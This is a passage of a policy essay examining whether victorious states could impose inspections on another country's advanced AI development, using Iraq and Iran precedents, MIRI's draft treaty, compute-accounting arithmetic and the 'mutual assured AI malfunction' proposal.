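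His argument closely matches Coe and Vaynman's model. An inspector's report on a bombed plant would show Israel and the United States what their bombs had missed. But Iran would behave the same way if it wanted to conceal its remaining uranium, and it may well have both motives. It had also restricted inspectors before the bombing, reducing their access in 2021 and removing some of their cameras in 2022. The attacks did far more damage to Iran's enrichment plants than inspectors could have done, but they also ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium.

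## Could victors impose inspections on advanced AI?

No government has forced inspections on another country's AI industry. Most people who write about limiting AI expect rivals to inspect each other by agreement. The serious argument for imposing inspections rests on six premises, some much stronger than others.

### The case for it

Suppose a war, a disaster caused by AI, or a decisive technical lead lets one state or coalition dictate terms to another. The stronger side forbids the other from building advanced AI and sends inspectors to check.

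The main reason for victors to impose inspections on advanced AI would be the size of the danger. Many experts see around a 10 per cent chance that future AI will cause human extinction, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. If MIRI is right about the danger, one secret project anywhere could be fatal, and a victor could not safely wait for consent.

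A victor could also station inspectors in data centres without opening its own sites in return, an advantage that negotiators lack. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most technical methods for checking AI need years of research before anyone can use them, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology.

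Training an advanced AI model is also conspicuous. Developers use thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. In *The Closing Window*, a third MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few for inference, which means running the finished model. A building with 100,000 chips is much easier to find than a room for growing bacteria.

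Imposing inspections on advanced AI would require a victor that could find the large data centres, tell forbidden work from ordinary use, set limits that stay meaningful, and restrain researchers. The victor would also have to stay willing to enforce the terms.

### Would there be a victor?

The United States and China, the two leading AI states, both have nuclear weapons, and neither is far ahead in AI. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). That lead is valuable to American companies, but it does not let the United States dictate terms to China.

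The lead would matter more if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a case in which AI systems design their own successors and make a decade of progress in a year. At that speed, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at the old pace. But they doubt that a rival would wait, because it would expect either to come under the leader's control or to suffer when the leader lost control of its AI. The rival would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first.

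Even a monopoly may not be enough to impose inspection. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but could not get the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States attacked neither country.

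A disaster might bring rivals together. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Such a shock could unite the great powers against a weaker state that refused to stop, although the shock itself would not defeat anyone. Imposed inspections are most plausible in this form, which resembles Iraq's position in 1991.

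### Finding the chips

Inspectors would have a good chance of finding large data centres. Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large sites, and a handful of factories make virtually all of the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed.

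Scher and colleagues propose a baseline declaration. Within 120 days, each state would move all clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. It would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers, and update the list every 90 days. Nobody could destroy chips without supervision, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Iraq's secret destruction of its missiles in 1991 shows why such a rule is useful.

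Chips that have already been sold are harder to trace than new ones, especially if they were smuggled. The danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips, so a register that covered 99 per cent of all chips could still leave out enough to matter. States may also refuse to show inspectors their military data centres. A victor could insist, but the visits would also show an enemy what to attack, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman's model describes. Chips gathered in a few places are easier to disable, and Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage.

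### Telling forbidden work from ordinary use

Inspectors who find a data centre still need to know what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one.

| What inspectors want to check | What they could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them and compare serial numbers with sales records | Older chips may have poor records |
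| Data centres | Visit, install cameras, stay on site | Military secrecy |
| Power use and network traffic | Compare readings with the declared work | Readings alone may not identify the work |
| Training records | Read the code and data, repeat samples of the work | Both sides must trust the computers used for checking |
| Finished models | Test a copy | Nobody can prove that no other copy exists |
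| Methods | Question researchers, review projects | Ideas leave little physical trace |
| People | Interview them, check their jobs, protect informers | Witnesses may be loyal or afraid |

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. Three use technology: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. The technical layers still have serious unsolved problems, so at present inspectors would depend mostly on people. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out small ones.

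One promising method is to account for computing time, much as inspectors drew up a material balance for Iraq's missiles. The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so at half that speed a run of that size takes about 560,000 chip-hours. A centre with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of them to rule out a forbidden run there that month. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

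Inspectors could check the declared part of the account by repeating samples of the work on computers that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart call such computers "a tall order", and think that power readings alone would probably not distinguish one kind of work from another. They are more hopeful about physically limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training with current methods needs much faster connections than inference does, so a centre with slow connections could serve customers but not train large models efficiently.

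A cruder option is for the victor to make the defeated country switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. Barnett suggests that states that distrust every monitoring method could do this. Inspectors could check it easily, but the country would lose all the ordinary benefits of its data centres.

All these methods are better at checking whether somebody is training a new model than at controlling an existing one. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett concludes that a state might delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it. Iraq had a similar problem proving it had destroyed its missiles, but it could dig up pieces of their engines as evidence.

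Inspectors also lack a good test for whether an AI system is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where experts can compare physical measurements with an objective standard. No comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. The draft treaty therefore limits the number of operations used in training, although Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do.

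### What happens to a fixed ceiling

Suppose that a victor lets a defeated state spend a fixed sum each year on running AI. Roodman and Bye report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen about 13-fold a year. If this continues, the same budget will buy 169 times (13 × 13) as much work of the same quality after two years. They compare this two-year change to the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296.

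In January 2025, for example, it cost about 30 cents a question for AI to score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. A budget of $1 million would have paid for about 3.3 million questions at the first price and 2.5 billion at the second.

The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given benchmark score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

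More importantly, the figure measures the cost of using finished models, not the compute needed to train them. Most proposals limit training compute, and estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the amount needed vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a 3-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study, and Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about 10-fold, but it comes from little data and an unreliable method.

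| Estimate | Yearly fall | How far a fixed limit stretches in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 9 times |
| Training compute, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 4 to 36 times |
| Training compute, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10-fold | About 100 times |
| Training compute, range in Barnett | 3- to 60-fold | 9 to 3,600 times |
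| Cost of use, Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 169 times |

Even the slower rates would soon weaken the draft treaty's ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, developers could train an equally good model within the limit after one year. After a little over four years, a model that now needs 10^24 operations would need only 10^22, and the treaty requires no approval below that level.

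A low limit on training compute might remain effective for longer than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many algorithmic improvements save compute only in large training runs. If so, a state limited to small runs would benefit less from them.

The 1922 limits on German aircraft capped performance, so they became more restrictive as aircraft technology improved. A limit on compute becomes less restrictive over time, because developers can do more with the same amount of compute every year. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues therefore lets officials lower the limit and bans research that would make lowering it necessary.

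Both remedies would be harder to apply in a one-sided regime. If the victor kept lowering the compute ceiling, the defeated state's allowance would shrink even though it had complied, which would worsen the assurance problem. And if the victor continued its own AI research, any methods it published or failed to keep secret would help the defeated state get more out of its permitted compute.

### Restraining researchers

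Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, and that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview these people, check where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. A government that moved many of them into a secret programme would have trouble hiding their absence.

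About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. UNSCOM needed years to identify the staff of Iraq's biological weapons programme, even though Iraq was a single country under sanctions.

The treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, but allow work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. The Allies tried something similar in occupied Germany, where officers had to judge a project's purpose before its results were known. This distinction may be harder to make in AI, because a better training method for a medical model might also improve a general one.

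Scher and colleagues cite Operation Paperclip as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. But Paperclip preserved weapons skills, so it is evidence that governments can move experts, but little evidence that they can stop a field of research. Scher and colleagues warn that a precedent shows only that a measure is possible, not that it will work.

If AI systems can do AI research, rules that track human researchers will be far less effective. The draft treaty assumed that models available in August 2025 were not clearly good enough to speed up this research much, but that assumption gets weaker with every generation of models.

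### Keeping the victor interested

The Allies lost interest in disarming Germany within seven years. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, until researchers have shown for years that they can make AI systems do what people intend. A victor would have to keep inspecting through many elections and changes of alliance, while its own companies looked for customers in the defeated country.

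The terms would also need a believable end. Finke examined eight earlier arrangements, including treaties on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, and found that none stated precise conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends a fixed period for AI limits and a new organisation, created at the start, to work out when development can safely resume. His advice was meant for states that had joined voluntarily, but a defeated state would need a promised end even more, because Iraq's experience suggests that it would not expect the victor to relax the terms.

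A victor would also have a financial reason to delay lifting the limits. In Finke's analysis, companies that want to build AI would work hard to meet the formal conditions for ending the limits, and others might spend money to keep them in place after AI had become safe. Under an imposed regime, the victor's companies would gain while a competitor was shut out, and their own government would decide whether it could return.

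### Two plans that use coercion

MIRI's draft treaty comes closest to imposed inspection. The United States and China would lead a coalition and accept the same limits as everyone else. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and would be present at the site. Members that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

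The treaty is much harsher towards states that stay out or break the rules. The coalition would cut off their supply of AI chips. If credible evidence showed that a state was working towards superintelligence, members could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. They would normally have to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it afterwards.

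A small country that joined under these conditions would be in much the same position as a defeated one, accepting foreign inspectors because refusing could mean sanctions or air strikes. The important difference is that the countries inspecting it would have to obey the same limits. Power within the coalition would still be unequal. Challenge inspections need the unanimous approval of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself, but a small country could not.

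Scher and colleagues name UNSCOM and the 1998 bombing of Iraq among their precedents, along with the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Both cases count against combining force with inspection, because Iraq did not let UNSCOM back in after the bombing and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed plants.

The other plan comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state trying to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would start with spying and hidden sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if these failed, strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would hold every state back, even without a treaty.

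Inspection has a smaller role in this plan. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and a state that wanted to protect its ordinary AI services would have a reason to agree. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site was complying, which would reduce the risk of revealing targets and trade secrets. Unlike inspections imposed by victors, these would rely on mutual threats between states that had not defeated each other.

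| | Iraq after 1991 | MIRI's draft treaty | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces limits | Iraq | Members, and in practice everyone else | Any state seeking dominance |
| Who checks | UN inspectors | The United States, China and a joint technical body | Rival intelligence services, and inspectors if states agree |
| Penalty for refusing | Sanctions, bombing | No chips, sanctions, sabotage, bombing as a last resort | Sabotage, then possibly strikes |
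| Whether the inspecting states accept the same limits | No | Yes | Yes, because rivals can threaten them too |

Sabotage may not be a stable way to restrain AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became well protected against hackers and spies, missile attacks would be the only threat left. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war.

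### Agreements between rivals

Most authors assume that states would check each other, because they doubt that a major power would accept anything else. Baker and colleagues argue that a state that limits its AI alone could put itself at a strategic disadvantage, so it needs proof that others are limiting theirs too. Scher and Thiergart examine how the American and Chinese governments could check each other. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO in which neither side can switch off the other's chips, so a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

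The United States and China have not come close to any of this. Their officials held talks on AI in September 2026 while President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

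ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, whose passages on AI mention neither limits nor inspections. The announcements match almost word for word but differ on the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said the countries share a risk but continue to compete.

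The channel is still somewhat useful. MIRI lists hotlines between the two governments among the steps they could take immediately, and expects confidence-building to come before inspections. But setting up a hotline is a much smaller step than letting Chinese officials approve training runs in American data centres.

### Nuclear weapons

The most obvious objection to imposing inspections is that the states with the most advanced AI can destroy any country that tries. In 1998 the coalition could threaten Iraq without fearing for its own cities, but no country can threaten the United States or China without that fear.

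Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states have many options short of war, including cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion. They think strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how each side would respond to different acts. Such attacks may stop a project, but inspection requires people to enter buildings, read records and question staff for years, with local officials letting them in each time. Sabotage cannot secure that access if the government refuses.

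The objection is weaker for a state without nuclear weapons, especially if the great powers agree. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few states that refused to cooperate. But such states have few of the world's AI chips, so imposing inspections on them would not reduce the main danger.

### Legitimacy

The draft treaty justifies attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers extend it to attacks that are about to happen, but training an AI model is not an armed attack, even if the result may be dangerous. Members of a treaty also cannot remove a non-member's rights by agreeing among themselves that bombing it is lawful. The Security Council could authorise force, as it did against Iraq, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and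 France could each veto the decision.

Supporters can answer that the people who made the law did not foresee this kind of danger. If a project really puts everyone at risk of extinction, the country running it has no good claim to be left alone, because it would be imposing that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it.

This is a strong answer if the risk is as high as MIRI believes. Experts disagree about that, and a victor judging the danger of its rival's project would have a conflict of interest. Germans made the same objection in 1919, when the countries that had just fought them ruled on who was guilty of the war. A finding by a body that included neutral states and independent scientists would be more credible, but a victor might think it did not have time to wait for one.

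### Abuse by the victor

Inspectors in an AI company would see valuable secrets, and a victor could pass them to its own companies or armed forces. It is reasonable to fear this, because American intelligence used UNSCOM's equipment to spy on Iraq. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They recommend checking only large-scale computing, using methods that reveal as little as possible, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A victor could adopt these safeguards, but nobody could force it to keep them.

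The MIRI treaty would bar states that use force from seizing territory, changing a government or taking resources. They would also have to publish their targets and the conditions for ending their attacks. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. But its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers, but reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people unrivalled power over everyone else. This argument supports a halt that binds every country, but it counts against letting a victor stop its rivals and carry on building, since the victor's leaders would then hold that power and the defeated state would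 have no right to inspect them.
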